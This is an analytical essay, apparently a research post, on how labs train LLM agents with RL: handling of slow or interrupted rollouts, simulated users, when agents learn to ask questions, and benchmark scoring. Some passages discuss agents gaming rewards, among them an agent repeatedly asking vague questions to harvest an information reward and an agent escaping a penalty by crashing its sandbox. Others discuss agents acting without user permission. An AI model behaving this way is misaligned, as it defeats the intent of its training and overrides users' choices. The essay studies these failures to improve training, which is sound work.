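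Because the rule never excludes a success, the remaining scores in a group can add up to more than zero. In the flight-change example, the scores for the two successes and six failures add up to zero. If the rule excludes three of the failures, each scoring −0.25, the total becomes +0.75. If those three are long rollouts, training would reinforce persistence when it succeeds without fully discouraging it when it fails. DeepSeek doesn't report how many rollouts it excludes or how long they are.

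GRPO also penalises the model for moving away from a reference model. The usual estimate of this distance can produce too large a gradient when a token has become much rarer. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 10% and the current model gives it 0.1%, the ratio between them is 100, and the gradient pushes the probability back up with a strength of 100 − 1 = 99. DeepSeek multiplies the estimate by $\rho_t$, which changes this strength to $\rho_t \ln 100$, or about 4.6 when $\rho_t$ is 1. DeepSeek also found that some domains, such as mathematics, can do better with a weak penalty or none.

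The remaining two measures keep generation and training consistent. The generation and training programs may send identical text through different experts in a mixture-of-experts model, so DeepSeek records the experts used during generation and uses the same ones in training. It has done this since the March 2025 update of V3 and calls it crucial for stable RL.

DeepSeek excludes very unlikely tokens during generation, so it also records which tokens the model could choose from. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the system excludes the third. The probability of picking the first is then 60/90, or 67%. If the training software still used 60%, the ratio of training to generation probability would be 0.9 even though the model hadn't changed. Excluding the same token in training brings the ratio back to 1.

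### GLM-5 discards rollouts that are too old

For GLM-5, a model with 744 billion parameters, Zhipu kept the asynchronous design and added explicit rules for old rollouts. The generating GPUs collect rollouts until a set number are ready, then send the batch to the training GPUs (*GLM-5*, 2026). After a fixed number of updates, the training GPUs send back new parameters, so parts of one rollout can come from different versions of the model. Each time new parameters are sent back, Zhipu also resets the optimizer, the part of the training program that carries information over from earlier updates.

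A central program coordinates more than 1,000 rollouts at once and controls how many come from each type of task. Without this control, quick tasks would dominate. With equal numbers of slots, a 5-minute task produces 12 rollouts in the time a 60-minute task produces one. The program cannot correct an imbalance between quick and slow attempts at the same task.

Zhipu records the exact tokens that the model generated, along with their probabilities. If it saved only the text and split it into tokens again for training, a word might end up divided differently, and the rewards would no longer line up with the model's actual choices. The recorded probabilities also serve as $\pi_{\text{gen}}$, which saves Zhipu from storing every old version of the model. It then limits the ratio with

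$$f(\rho_t) = \begin{cases} \rho_t & \text{if } 1-\varepsilon_\ell < \rho_t < 1+\varepsilon_h, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A token outside the range has no effect, whether its rollout succeeded or failed. This is stricter than clipping, which would still reinforce a token that has become less likely if its rollout succeeded. GLM-5's reasoning training uses limits of $\varepsilon_\ell = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon_h = 0.28$, but Zhipu doesn't give the limits for agent training.

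The oldest model version in a long rollout generates the opening tokens, so these are the most likely to fall outside the range. They include any early question about an incomplete request. If the probability of asking that question has since doubled, the ratio is 2 and the question doesn't contribute to training, however useful it was, so only questions in more recent rollouts still have an effect.

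Zhipu also discards a whole rollout if

$$w' - w_0 > \tau,$$

where $w'$ is the number of the current model version, $w_0$ is the oldest version that wrote part of the rollout and $\tau$ is a limit, which Zhipu doesn't disclose. Suppose $\tau$ is 8 and new parameters arrive every five minutes. A rollout then becomes too old after 40 to 45 minutes, so all four of the 60-minute rollouts in the opening example would be lost, including any that succeeded. It makes no difference that recent versions wrote most of their text.

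Zhipu also excludes rollouts whose sandbox crashed for reasons unrelated to the model. If more than half of the group remains, it fills the gaps by repeating valid rollouts, and otherwise it drops the group. This is fairer than counting the crash as a failure, but it removes long rollouts more often than short ones. If a sandbox has a 0.5% chance of crashing each minute, it fails in 2.5% of 5-minute rollouts and 26% of 60-minute ones. Zhipu also has to identify the cause of each crash correctly, because an agent that destroys its own sandbox would otherwise escape the penalty.

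Zhipu reduces these losses by speeding up the slowest rollouts. GLM-5 can predict several tokens at a time, which helps most when only a few slow rollouts are still running. Separate GPUs process long histories, so this work doesn't interrupt other rollouts that are generating text. Zhipu also sends all the requests from one rollout to the same group of GPUs, which can reuse their earlier calculations instead of processing the whole history again.

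### DeepSeek-V4 resumes after interruptions

On DeepSeek's cluster, an urgent job can take over another job's GPUs at any time, and hardware failures are common. *DeepSeek-V4* calls it "mathematically incorrect to regenerate unfinished requests from scratch" after such interruptions, because short responses are more likely to finish before an interruption, so restarting the unfinished ones would bias the rollouts toward short responses.

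The size of this effect depends on how often rollouts are interrupted. If interruptions occur at random, once an hour on average, the chance of finishing undisturbed is 92% for a 5-minute rollout and 37% for a 60-minute one. A restarted attempt makes new random choices, so it may turn out short. In the opening example, restarting would reduce the share of 60-minute rollouts among those that finish from 6.25% to 2.6%.

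DeepSeek avoids this bias by saving each token as soon as the model generates it. It also saves the cache of the model's intermediate calculations, so that generation can continue from the same point. If a hardware failure destroys the cache, the system recalculates it from the saved tokens. Restarting from the beginning with the same random choices would also avoid the bias, provided the software gave identical results each time, but a rollout interrupted after 50 minutes would have to repeat those 50 minutes of generation.

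The agent's sandbox has to survive the interruption as well. DeepSeek's sandbox platform, DSec, keeps the sandbox along with a log of every command and its result. When training resumes, DSec returns the saved results for commands that have already run. Running them again could change the outcome. For example, a command that adds a line to a file would add it twice.

*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepSeek's sandbox platform. A DSec cluster manages hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once, more than ten times the figure Moonshot gave for K2. It offers four kinds of environment: ready-made containers for single function calls, ordinary containers, small virtual machines (microVMs) with stronger isolation, and full virtual machines that can run any operating system. To start them quickly, DSec loads parts of a disk image only when the agent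 needs them. It can also resume a saved microVM within milliseconds, so pausing a rollout needn't cause much delay.

Preserving unfinished rollouts becomes more important as context windows grow. DeepSeek-V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, can both process a million tokens. At 50 tokens per second, an agent needs 100 minutes to write 300,000 tokens, not counting the time its tools take. If new parameters arrive every five minutes, 20 versions of the model contribute to that rollout.

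### Does losing slow rollouts make an agent less persistent?

DeepSeek argues that restarting interrupted rollouts makes a model "more prone to producing shorter sequences". This is true of imitation learning, because the model copies whatever mix of rollouts it is trained on. The effect is less direct in RL with group-relative scoring, because a missing rollout is neither rewarded nor penalised.

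Take 1,000 finished rollouts on similar tasks, and suppose that slow attempts succeed 80% of the time and quick ones 50%. For simplicity, compare each reward with the mean of all 1,000:

| Treatment of slow rollouts | Slow rollouts per 1,000 | Sum of their scores |
|---|---|---|
| All kept | 62.5 | +17.6 |
| Restarted after interruptions | 26 | +7.6 |
| All dropped | 0 | 0 |

Restarting slow attempts weakens the lesson that slow, careful work is worthwhile, and dropping them removes it. The opposite lesson is weakened just as much. If slow attempts succeeded only 20% of the time, their scores would total −17.6 with neither method, −7.6 with restarting and 0 with dropping, so the model would also be slower to learn that some long attempts are pointless. Other parts of training then have more influence over how long the agent works. Length penalties favour shorter work, and filters that keep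 only successes can favour continuing.

The reports disclose only some of the rules that determine which rollouts a model learns from:

| Model | Slow or interrupted rollouts | Rule for old rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | paused and resumed in the next iteration | no age limit stated |
| GLM-4.5 | continue while training runs, for agent tasks | not stated |
| Qwen3 | not stated | not stated |
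| DeepSeek-V3.2 | not stated | excludes below-average rollouts past a threshold, value not given |
| GLM-5 | continue while training runs | drops rollouts past an age limit, value not given |
| DeepSeek-V4 | resumed from saved tokens | not stated |

On the published evidence, K2's and V4's systems do the most to preserve long rollouts. K2 penalises a rollout that exceeds its token budget, but not one slowed by long tests. GLM-5's age limit could exclude both kinds, or very few rollouts if the limit is generous.

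None of the reports measures this bias. A lab could do so by recording how long every rollout runs, including discarded ones, and publishing the share that reaches training at each duration. Comparing success rates at each duration would then show whether the continued work in the missing rollouts was mostly useful or wasted.

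## Simulated users and learning to ask

An agent can learn to ask useful questions only if it gets answers. In training, a simulated user provides them, and it determines what information the agent can get, how hard the agent has to work for it, and often when the conversation ends.

### Where a user takes part

For Kimi K2's SFT data, Moonshot had language models write user personas with varied preferences and ways of talking. One might write "Boston flight, Sat not Fri", while another describes a family wedding before getting to the request. Practice with both helps the model recognise the same request in different words. It doesn't necessarily teach the model to notice missing details, because a curt user and a talkative one can both supply everything it needs. A persona could leave a preference unstated, such as a traveller's dislike of early flights, but Moonshot doesn't disclose in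 *Kimi K2* whether its simulated users withhold any information.

Zhipu uses simulated users both to produce SFT data for GLM-4.5 and in multi-turn RL. In RL, the simulated user has information that the expert model needs, so an expert that never asks will fail unless it guesses well. The reward formula in *GLM-4.5* has no term for the number of questions, so a completed task earns a reward of 1 however many questions the expert asks.

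The Qwen team mentions no simulated user for Qwen3, and the feedback it describes comes from the environment where the model acts. DeepSeek doesn't mention using one to train V3.2 either, but it did use one to test the finished model. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the model played both the customer and the agent on τ²-Bench, and scored 63.8 on airline tasks, 81.1 on retail and 96.2 on telecom. A model's own phrasing may be easy for it to follow, so these scores might have been lower with a different simulated customer.

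Nobody plays the user in the coding and search tasks that the laboratories describe. This seems true even of the coding tasks that DeepSeek builds from real sessions for V4.1-Flash. A developer took part in the original session, but *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* doesn't mention anyone who could answer the agent during the training task.

### The customer in GLM-4.5's evaluation

Zhipu hasn't published the instructions it gave simulated users when training GLM-4.5. It has published an example of the instructions it gave them when testing the model on TAU-bench, where an agent serves the customers of a shop or an airline. This prompt affects GLM-4.5's benchmark scores but wasn't used in training, and Zhipu doesn't say whether the simulated users in training followed similar rules.

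The simulated customer has a hidden instruction, such as exchanging a red item for a blue one. It writes one line at a time and reveals only what the current step requires. If the agent asks for something outside the instruction, the customer must say it doesn't remember and offer a detail the instruction does contain. For example, if the agent asks for an order number, the customer might give a name and postcode and ask the agent to look up the order.

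Zhipu doesn't let the simulated customer relax a date or a budget, or accept something "similar" when the instruction says "same". Anything the instruction leaves out may change. For example, if it only asks for blue instead of red, the customer can accept any size.

The customer can't end the conversation until it has stated every requirement, the agent has completed every task, and the customer has checked that the agent hasn't missed anything. The only exception is when the agent's system explicitly can't do what the customer wants for technical reasons. The customer then accepts a transfer to a human.

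Such a customer tests whether an agent can collect details over several messages, remember them, and find a record without the usual reference number. But if the agent forgets the second of two exchanges, the customer is supposed to notice and remind it, whereas a real customer might notice only when the parcel arrives. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the agent checks its own work before declaring the task finished.

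The rules don't make the simulated customer impatient or annoyed by needless questions, although an individual instruction can include a personality. An agent that asks for the postcode three times will probably get an answer each time. The customer also doesn't change its mind partway through, and it has no preferences beyond those in the instruction. Most people who exchange a red shirt for a blue one expect the same size, but if the instruction doesn't mention size and the agent asks, the customer can only say that it has no preference.

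The rules also don't cover justified refusals. If the airline's policy forbids a change, the obstacle isn't technical, so a simulated customer who follows the prompt literally will keep asking. This tests whether the agent sticks to the policy under pressure, but a real traveller might ask about other options, or complain and hang up.

### When a question pays

The presence of a user changes what training rewards, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a request is unclear and a guess is right 60% of the time. The agent guesses in 10 of 20 rollouts and asks in the other 10. If nobody answers, asking gets a reward of 0. If a user answers, 90% of the rollouts where it asks succeed.

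| Situation | Average reward for guessing | Average reward for asking | Mean of the group | Score for guessing | Score for asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody answers | 0.6 | 0 | 0.30 | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| A user answers | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.75 | −0.15 | +0.15 |
| A user answers, one question costs 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.70 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| A user answers, the agent asks three questions at 0.1 each | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

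The same behaviour gets opposite scores in the first two rows, although the request is equally unclear in both. An agent trained only on tasks like the one in the first row learns to guess, which is the best it can do there.

The cost makes the agent more selective. Let $g$ be the chance that a guess is right, $s$ the chance of success after asking, $n$ the number of questions and $c$ the cost of each. Asking has the higher expected reward when

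$$s - nc > g.$$

With $s = 0.9$ and no penalty for asking, training favours a question even when a guess would be right 85% of the time. A user would have to answer 20 such questions to gain one more correct result. With a penalty of 0.1, asking a single question raises the expected reward only if the guess has less than an 80% chance of being right. The agent can learn when to ask only if the request or the tool results indicate how uncertain the guess is.

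Now suppose the agent can't tell whether a user is present. If a share $f$ of the training tasks includes a user, asking gets an average reward of $0.9f$ and guessing still gets 0.6, so asking is better only if more than two thirds of the tasks have a user. This is a worst case, because agents can often tell the two kinds of task apart. But when the tasks look alike, an agent trained mostly without users could learn to guess, even if it gets some practice with them.

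*MUA-RL* (2025) trains agents with a simulated user who responds during training. After a short imitation phase, the team used GRPO to train its models on live conversations with this user that also involved tools. On TAU-bench, τ²-Bench and two other benchmarks, the trained models beat both their original versions and versions trained only by imitation. In several cases, they matched or exceeded much larger models, including GPT-4o and the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3. This is good evidence that practising with a simulated user helps an agent complete tasks that involve a user. Higher success rates alone don't show that the agent asks better questions, since it could have improved at calling tools or following the rules it was given.

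### Asking for a fact and asking for permission

The agent does not know which Saturday flight the traveller prefers. If it books the wrong one, the booking database ends up in the wrong state and the reward is 0, so rewarding the outcome gives the agent a reason to ask.

Asking for permission is different because the agent already knows what it is going to do. Suppose the only suitable ticket isn't refundable, and 95% of travellers would accept that. An agent that buys it immediately is right 95% of the time, so its average reward is 0.95. An agent that asks first always gets the right result, but a penalty of 0.1 per question reduces its reward to 0.9. Training therefore favours buying without asking, even though one traveller in twenty loses money on a ticket they didn't want.

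Asking for the missing fact raised the success rate by 30 percentage points, but asking for permission raises it by only 5. An unwanted purchase also gets the same reward as any other failure, although the traveller can't undo it. If the laboratory scored such a purchase at −5, buying without asking would have an average reward of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−5) = 0.70, and asking would become the better choice.

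In synthetic tasks, even the 5 points can disappear. The model that writes the task usually specifies what the user wants and writes a check for that result, so the simulated user will always agree to it. Every rollout that ends with the right booking then gets a reward of 1, whether or not the agent asked. To learn to ask for permission, the agent needs some simulated users who say no, and a check that fails any purchase made without the user's approval.

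GLM-4.5's reward for whole tasks could include such a check, because its completion test has access to what the user told the agent, but Zhipu doesn't describe one.

### Cooperative users and vague questions

A simulated user who answers everything can teach an agent bad habits, as *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) found in preliminary experiments. Its simulated user was instructed, much like Zhipu's TAU-bench customer, to write one message at a time, reveal details gradually, and claim not to remember anything outside its instruction. The agent's reward depended on how much information it obtained.

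The agent quickly learned to ask repeatedly whether the user had anything to add. The cooperative user answered each vague question by revealing the next detail. This strategy earned the agent high rewards in training but failed on more complex tasks, where it had to find out a precise constraint. The team considers the behavior a form of reward hacking.

Replacing the information reward with one for the final outcome wouldn't remove the problem. If four vague questions get the agent everything it needs, the task succeeds and the reward is 1, the same as after one precise question. With a penalty of 0.1 per question, the reward is 0.6 after the four vague questions and 0.9 after the precise one. A penalty can therefore discourage vague questions as well as unnecessary ones.

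Another remedy is to make the simulated user less generous. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) simulates a user who has asked an ambiguous question and knows what they meant. The user answers each clarifying question in one sentence, using only that background. If it doesn't contain the answer, they reply "That is irrelevant", so the agent gains nothing from a badly aimed question. Real people are often more helpful and may answer the question the agent should have asked.

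*IntentRL* (2026) describes an agent that asks questions before a long research task. In its evaluation, the simulated user combines fixed rules with a language model. The rules measure how closely a question repeats an earlier one (threshold 0.92) and how relevant it is to what the user wants (threshold 0.8). The team allows at most nine rounds of questions because that limit best balanced efficiency and report quality in its tests. Nine rounds may be reasonable before several hours of research, but would be far too many for a short task such as changing a flight.

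The right number of questions therefore depends on the task, and success rates alone can't determine it. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) started with complete specifications and withheld parts of them, varying how much was missing and how much interaction the agent was allowed. It then tested the trained assistants with users and measured both output quality and the burden of the interaction. An agent that got everything right after asking twelve questions would do well on quality and badly on burden, but GLM-4.5's reward would give it full marks.

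### When part of the answer gets lost

Even a willing user can leave something out. To test how this affects training, *Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed parts of a simulated user's replies. Each sentence had a fixed chance, 20% or 40%, of being replaced with "[inaudible]" before it reached the agent, and the simulated user wasn't shown which sentences were lost. This kept the user's knowledge, goals and manner the same, which a prompt asking for vaguer replies might not have done.

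The team trained Qwen3.5 models with 2 and 4 billion parameters using GRPO, with a larger open model as the user. It tested them on the retail tasks of τ²-Bench and on ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks for restaurants, hotels, trains and attractions. The success rates of the 4-billion-parameter model, in percent, were:

| User in training | τ²-Bench, complete replies | τ²-Bench, 40% lost | ToolWOZ, complete replies | ToolWOZ, 40% lost |
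|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.7 | 32.0 | 77.3 | 69.0 |
| Complete replies | 53.9 | 41.2 | 85.5 | 74.6 |
| 20% of sentences lost | 45.1 | 40.2 | 84.0 | 77.1 |
| 40% of sentences lost | 47.1 | 39.2 | 85.9 | 74.8 |

Missing sentences in the replies lowered success however the team had trained the model, and training with incomplete replies didn't reliably help. On τ²-Bench, the model trained with complete replies remained slightly ahead even when 40% of the sentences were missing. On ToolWOZ, the largest advantage from training with incomplete replies was about 3 points, but three runs of the same configuration differed by up to 6.1 points. Mixing complete and incomplete replies, or gradually removing more sentences during training, didn't raise success with incomplete replies by more than this variation between runs either.

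Luck may explain part of this result. Suppose a task depends on two details, which the user gives in separate sentences. With a 40% loss, both arrive in only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of rollouts, or about three in a group of eight. Those three are more likely to succeed even if the agent does nothing special. Group-relative scoring then reinforces whatever the agent did in those rollouts, along with any good questions it asked in the others.

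Bao and colleagues found that a prompt could make the agent ask more often but did little to improve its success. When the prompt said that the customer's replies might be incomplete, the agent asked five times as often after a loss. With 40% of sentences missing on ToolWOZ, success rose by 1.9 points for the untrained model and fell by 1.2 points for the one trained with complete replies. RL training improved success by 16.8 points in the same comparison.

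The agent was poor at recognising which details it lacked. It listed as missing about half of the details it had already received, so many of its extra questions were probably unnecessary. When the team told the agent exactly which details were missing, it still didn't act on this. The team also restarted 150 conversations from points where a needed detail seemed to have been lost. A single request at the right moment recovered far more than asking every time a sentence was missing.

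These results are compatible with the large gain that Lyu and colleagues got from incomplete requests and a simulated user. Their baseline used complete instructions and no user, whereas Bao and colleagues compared two kinds of user that could both answer questions. Having a user in training may therefore matter much more than making that user difficult.

### Giving credit to the right question

Because ordinary GRPO scores whole rollouts, a well-timed question gets no more credit than a pointless search in the same rollout. Bao and colleagues' alternative, STAGPO, has the agent write a short note, hidden from the user, before each action. The note lists what the task requires, what is still missing, and what the agent has tried. Training then takes turns from different rollouts and compares those in which the agent was working on the same action, knew the same kinds of details, and had the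 same outcome from its last tool call.

Leaving aside a limit on extreme values, turn $t$ of rollout $i$ gets the score

$$A_{i,t} = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma} + \frac{G_{i,t} - \bar G}{\sigma}, \qquad G_{i,t} = 0.95^{\,T_i - t} R_i.$$

Here $R_i$ is the rollout's reward, and $\bar R$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for the task. $T_i$ is the rollout's last turn, and $\bar G$ is the mean of $G$ over all turns in the same situation. The first term is the usual score for the whole rollout. The second depends on how well the rollout did compared with others that passed through the same situation, and is slightly higher if the agent finished sooner.

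Suppose five of eight rollouts succeed, giving a mean of 0.625 and a standard deviation of about 0.48. In three of the eight, the traveller's date gets lost. One agent asks for it again and succeeds four turns later, while the other two search with a guessed date and fail. Under GRPO, the question scores +0.77, like every other turn in its rollout. With the second term, the question's $G$ is 0.95⁴, or 0.81, against a mean of 0.27 for the three turns, which adds 1.12 and brings its score to about +1.90. The two guesses go from −1.29 to −1.85.

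When trained and tested with a 40% loss, the 2-billion-parameter model scored 76.8% on ToolWOZ with STAGPO and 72.0% with GRPO. The larger model scored 81.5% with STAGPO and 74.8% with GRPO. On τ²-Bench, STAGPO's lead with the larger model was only 3.5 points. Its 4.8-point lead with the smaller model on ToolWOZ could partly be chance, given the spread between runs.

STAGPO also started from a model fine-tuned on 33 of its own conversations, whereas GRPO started from the original model. That head start probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because UserRL, an earlier method for training assistants with simulated users, had the same start and reached only 57.9% and 59.1% on the same ToolWOZ tests. STAGPO can make its comparison only when a situation occurs in at least three rollouts. By the end of training, 48% of turns met this condition.

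### How simulated users differ from people

The experiments with lost sentences still use a patient, cooperative user. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues at Meta, 2026) measures how much this kind of user distorts the difficulty of a task. A fixed GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 63.6% of TAU-bench conversations with real users. When any of three leading commercial models played the user, the same agent succeeded in 82.4% to 84.4%, so its failure rate fell by more than half.

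Using a weaker model as the user doesn't solve the problem. When small Qwen3.5 models that had only been pre-trained played the user, the agent's success rate fell to about 48%, which is too low by a similar margin. Models built to simulate users came closer, with errors of at most 10.3 points.

The commercial models probably make poor users because their developers trained them as assistants. They tend to be explicit, well organised and helpful, while people can be ambiguous or lose patience. In RL, a simulated user like this can inflate the reward for asking. In the earlier illustration, asking gains 30 points if the user always gives a useful answer. If a real user does so only 60% of the time, the gain shrinks to about 18 points, assuming the agent falls back on its guess when the answer is useless. A penalty of 0.2 per question would then make guessing the better choice.

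To build a more realistic simulated user, Phan and colleagues first trained a Qwen3.5 model to predict the human side of conversations with assistants. They then trained it on data in which people had explained why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply. The model learned to write a private thought before each public message. When simulating a traveller, for example, it might write "I already told you I can't fly early" as the thought and only "Anything else?" as the message.

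Finally, they used RL to teach the simulator 13 kinds of behaviour they had found in the conversations. These include judging the agent by criteria the user never states, gradually changing the requirements, and failing to cooperate with clarifying questions. Each behaviour has to fit the facts of a customer-support case. For example, the simulator can only withhold information that the customer has. These behaviours cover much of what Zhipu's TAU-bench customer leaves out.

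Phan and colleagues then trained agents in eight environments, with either the new simulator or GPT-5.5 as the user. The agents trained with the new simulator did better with all nine simulated users that they hadn't met in training. This test is more relevant than one with the training user, because a realistic simulator is partly meant to prepare agents for users they haven't met. But all nine users were language models, whereas an earlier study by Suh and colleagues also tested its trained assistants with 283 people.

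The simulator's private thoughts can also serve as feedback. In an extension of the method, a coaching model turns the user's thought and next message into a short note, such as "the traveller has ruled out early flights". A copy of the agent that is given the note then assigns probabilities to each token of the reply the agent had already written, and training moves the agent towards those probabilities. The agent is not given the thought or the note. This again improved results with all nine users, and it gives the agent feedback on a needless question even when the task succeeds.

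These results seem to conflict with the finding that harder users don't help in training. This may be because Bao and colleagues removed sentences at random, so the agent could learn little about when to expect missing information. People leave things out in more regular ways. For example, a traveller who asks for "something cheaper" often has a price limit in mind, and an agent can learn to ask for it. The two teams also used different training tasks, so comparing their results can't settle the question.

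### Users reconstructed from real conversations

To train V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek recreates failures that its employees report, including how the user interacted with the agent. The resulting environments contain either a single request or a conversation over several turns. For example, if an employee complained that the agent had cancelled a booking without asking, DeepSeek could recreate the booking system and the conversation and have a newer model attempt the same task.

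DeepSeek doesn't say who plays the user in these environments. Replaying the employee's original messages would work only as long as the new model behaves like the old one. If the old agent cancelled without asking first, the record contains no reply to such a question, and the employee's next message might be the complaint. If the new agent does ask, the reply has to come from somewhere else, most likely a language model that is given the rest of the conversation. That model could again be more helpful than the employee was.

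The choice of conversations also matters. An AI laboratory's employees know what an agent can do and may write clearer requests than most customers. They are also more likely to report an obvious failure than a needless question that took ten seconds to answer. Training on their reports could therefore teach an agent to avoid visible mistakes, but not much about when its questions become a nuisance.

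## The benchmarks the reports aim at

Laboratories also judge their agents on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with fixed scoring rules. They publish the scores to compare a new model with its rivals, so a habit that lowers the scores makes the model look worse even if users like it. If a benchmark gives no credit for asking a good question, a laboratory that trains for high scores has little reason to teach its agent to ask one.

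### What earns a point

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems that people selected from a larger set, each based on a real GitHub issue in a Python project. For example, an issue might report that a calendar program crashes when it adds a year to 29 February. The agent gets the issue and the project, and edits the code. The benchmark then runs tests that the agent hasn't seen. The agent gets a point only if the test for the crash, which failed before the edit, now passes and all the tests of other functions still pass.

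The issue may not specify whether the new date should be 28 February or 1 March. If the developers chose 28 February and their test checks for it, an agent that picks 1 March fails. The agent can't ask which date is right, because no user takes part. Terminal-Bench works similarly. The agent might have to set up a web server from the command line, and tests then check the result.

Each BrowseComp question has one correct answer, which earns a point. A question might describe a novelist by the countries where she studied and a prize she refused, and ask for the title of her second book. If the agent has narrowed the search to two equally likely titles, naming one of them earns half a point on average, while reporting that it couldn't decide earns nothing.

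TAU-bench adds a customer, played by a language model, and a written policy that the agent has to follow. To pass a task, the agent mainly has to leave the shop's or airline's database in the right state at the end of the conversation. Suppose a traveller with one of the cheapest tickets wants to move a flight, but the policy forbids changes to those tickets. The booking should stay unchanged, so an agent that gives in to the traveller fails the task. In other tasks, the agent needs details that only the customer has.

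τ²-Bench keeps the retail and airline tasks and adds telecom support, where the customer can use tools too. If a phone has no connection, for example, the agent may be unable to see the phone's settings and have to ask the customer to check them and switch off aeroplane mode. An agent that never talks to the customer can't solve such an item, however well it uses its own tools.

BFCL V3 and ACEBench mostly test whether the agent makes the correct calls. For example, a user might ask for a restaurant table without giving the date that the booking function requires. The agent should ask for the date, and if it invents one, it gets the item wrong. *Kimi K2* describes ACEBench as covering 4,500 functions with about 2,000 annotated items in English and Chinese, divided into three tracks. The normal track tests ordinary calls, the special track contains imperfect requests and requests that the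 tools can't fulfil, and the agent track has longer tasks in a sandbox.

### The scores of 2025

The following scores, which Moonshot and Zhipu published in the summer of 2025, are now out of date. Zhipu measured 7.9 for Kimi K2 on BrowseComp, and a year later Moonshot reported 91.2 for Kimi K3, although K3 had a thinking mode and much more room for its searches.

| Benchmark | Kimi K2 | GLM-4.5 | Qwen3-235B | DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) |
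|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 65.8 | 64.2 | 34.4 | 38.8 |
| Terminal-Bench | 25.0 | 37.5 | 6.6 | 16.3 |
| BrowseComp | 7.9 | 26.4 | – | – |
| TAU-bench retail | 73.9 | 79.7 | – | – |
| TAU-bench airline | 51.2 | 60.4 | – | – |
| τ²-Bench retail | 70.6 | – | 57.0 | 69.1 |
| τ²-Bench airline | 56.5 | – | 26.5 | 39.0 |
| τ²-Bench telecom | 65.8 | – | 22.1 | 32.5 |
| BFCL V3 | 71.1 | 77.8 | – | – |
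| ACEBench (English) | 76.5 | – | 70.5 | 72.7 |

All the Qwen3 and DeepSeek figures come from Moonshot's report, so a competitor chose the settings. Moonshot ran every model without extended reasoning, which may have lowered Qwen3's scores because it also has a thinking mode. Zhipu intends GLM-4.5's thinking mode for agent tasks and presumably used it in these tests, so the GLM-4.5 scores aren't directly comparable with the others.

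The harness, or agent framework, also affects the scores. K2 solved 51.8% of SWE-bench Verified when it had to write a single patch without running any tests, and 65.8% when it had a command line and an editor. It reached 71.6% when Moonshot let it make several attempts and used an internal checking model to pick the best. These differences are much larger than the 1.6-point gap between K2 and GLM-4.5, which amounts to eight problems and could easily be due to chance.

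The simulated customer also matters. For TAU-bench, Zhipu used its own "optimized" version of it, with the strict instructions described in the previous section. K2 scored 73.9 on retail tasks and 51.2 on airline tasks in Zhipu's test. In Moonshot's test on τ²-Bench, it scored lower on retail tasks and higher on airline tasks, at 56.5. GLM-4.5's 60.4 on airline tasks in Zhipu's test is not directly comparable with that 56.5, because the benchmarks and the simulated customers were different.

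### Do the benchmarks favour working alone?

The case for this claim rests on what the scoring rules leave out:

| Benchmark | A useful question | A partial result | A justified stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench | no answer, no credit | no credit | no credit |
| BrowseComp | no answer, no credit | no credit | no credit |
| TAU-bench, τ²-Bench | pays if the answer leads to the right state | no credit | full credit if the policy forbids the request |
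| BFCL V3, ACEBench | the right move on some items | usually no credit | full credit on items the tools can't solve |

On the coding and search benchmarks, as with the all-or-nothing training rewards, an agent never scores higher for stopping than for trying.

However, the customer-service benchmarks are a serious counterexample. An agent loses credit on TAU-bench if it changes the wrong booking because it didn't ask, or if it breaks the policy to please the customer. K2's biggest lead over DeepSeek-V3 in the table is 33.3 points on telecom tasks, where it also beat Claude Opus 4 by 8.8 points. The agent has to act through the customer in those tasks, so at least one of the four laboratories produced a model that does this well.

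These benchmarks only partly test whether an agent asks or refuses when it should. Asking a customer to switch off aeroplane mode is different from asking what the customer wants. A check of the database alone can't distinguish an agent that refuses a forbidden change from one that never replies, because both leave the booking unchanged. TAU-bench doesn't penalise needless questions unless they confuse the conversation so much that the task fails. Moonshot reports only an overall score for ACEBench, so outsiders can't see how K2 did on the special track, where the agent has to notice that something is missing.

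The effect of asking questions on a model's average score depends on the mix of benchmarks. *GLM-4.5* averages 12 of them in its headline comparison. Seven test knowledge, mathematics, science and short programming problems. Another three, SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench and BrowseComp, test agents but provide nobody to answer their questions. Only the remaining two, TAU-bench and BFCL V3, can reward a question. Suppose a change in training makes the model ask more often, which raises its TAU-bench score by 6 points but lowers its score on each of the three benchmarks where nobody answers by 2. If its other scores hold steady, the average stays the same. A loss of 3 points on each of the three would lower the average and make the change look like a mistake.

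A model that can tell the settings apart avoids this loss, so the benchmarks favor an agent that asks questions of customers but not of developers. This is bad for developers whose requests are incomplete.

For its one coding test with human participants, CC-Bench, Zhipu wrote 52 programming tasks and had experts work through them with each model inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The expert began with a standard prompt, then responded to the model's output until the task was complete or had failed. GLM-4.5 won 28 of its 52 comparisons with Kimi K2, tied 9 and lost 15. Against Claude Sonnet 4 it won 21, tied 5 and lost 26.

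In this set-up, a question about 28 February or 1 March could get an answer and lead to a better program. Zhipu compared the models mainly on task completion, so a question could help in the same indirect way as on TAU-bench. For ties, it considered the share of tool calls that worked and the number of tokens used. Asking a question uses tokens, so when two models both complete the task, the one that asked is slightly more likely to lose. Still, CC-Bench shows that a laboratory can test coding agents with a user in the loop. Such tests are probably rare because they take expert time for every model and task.

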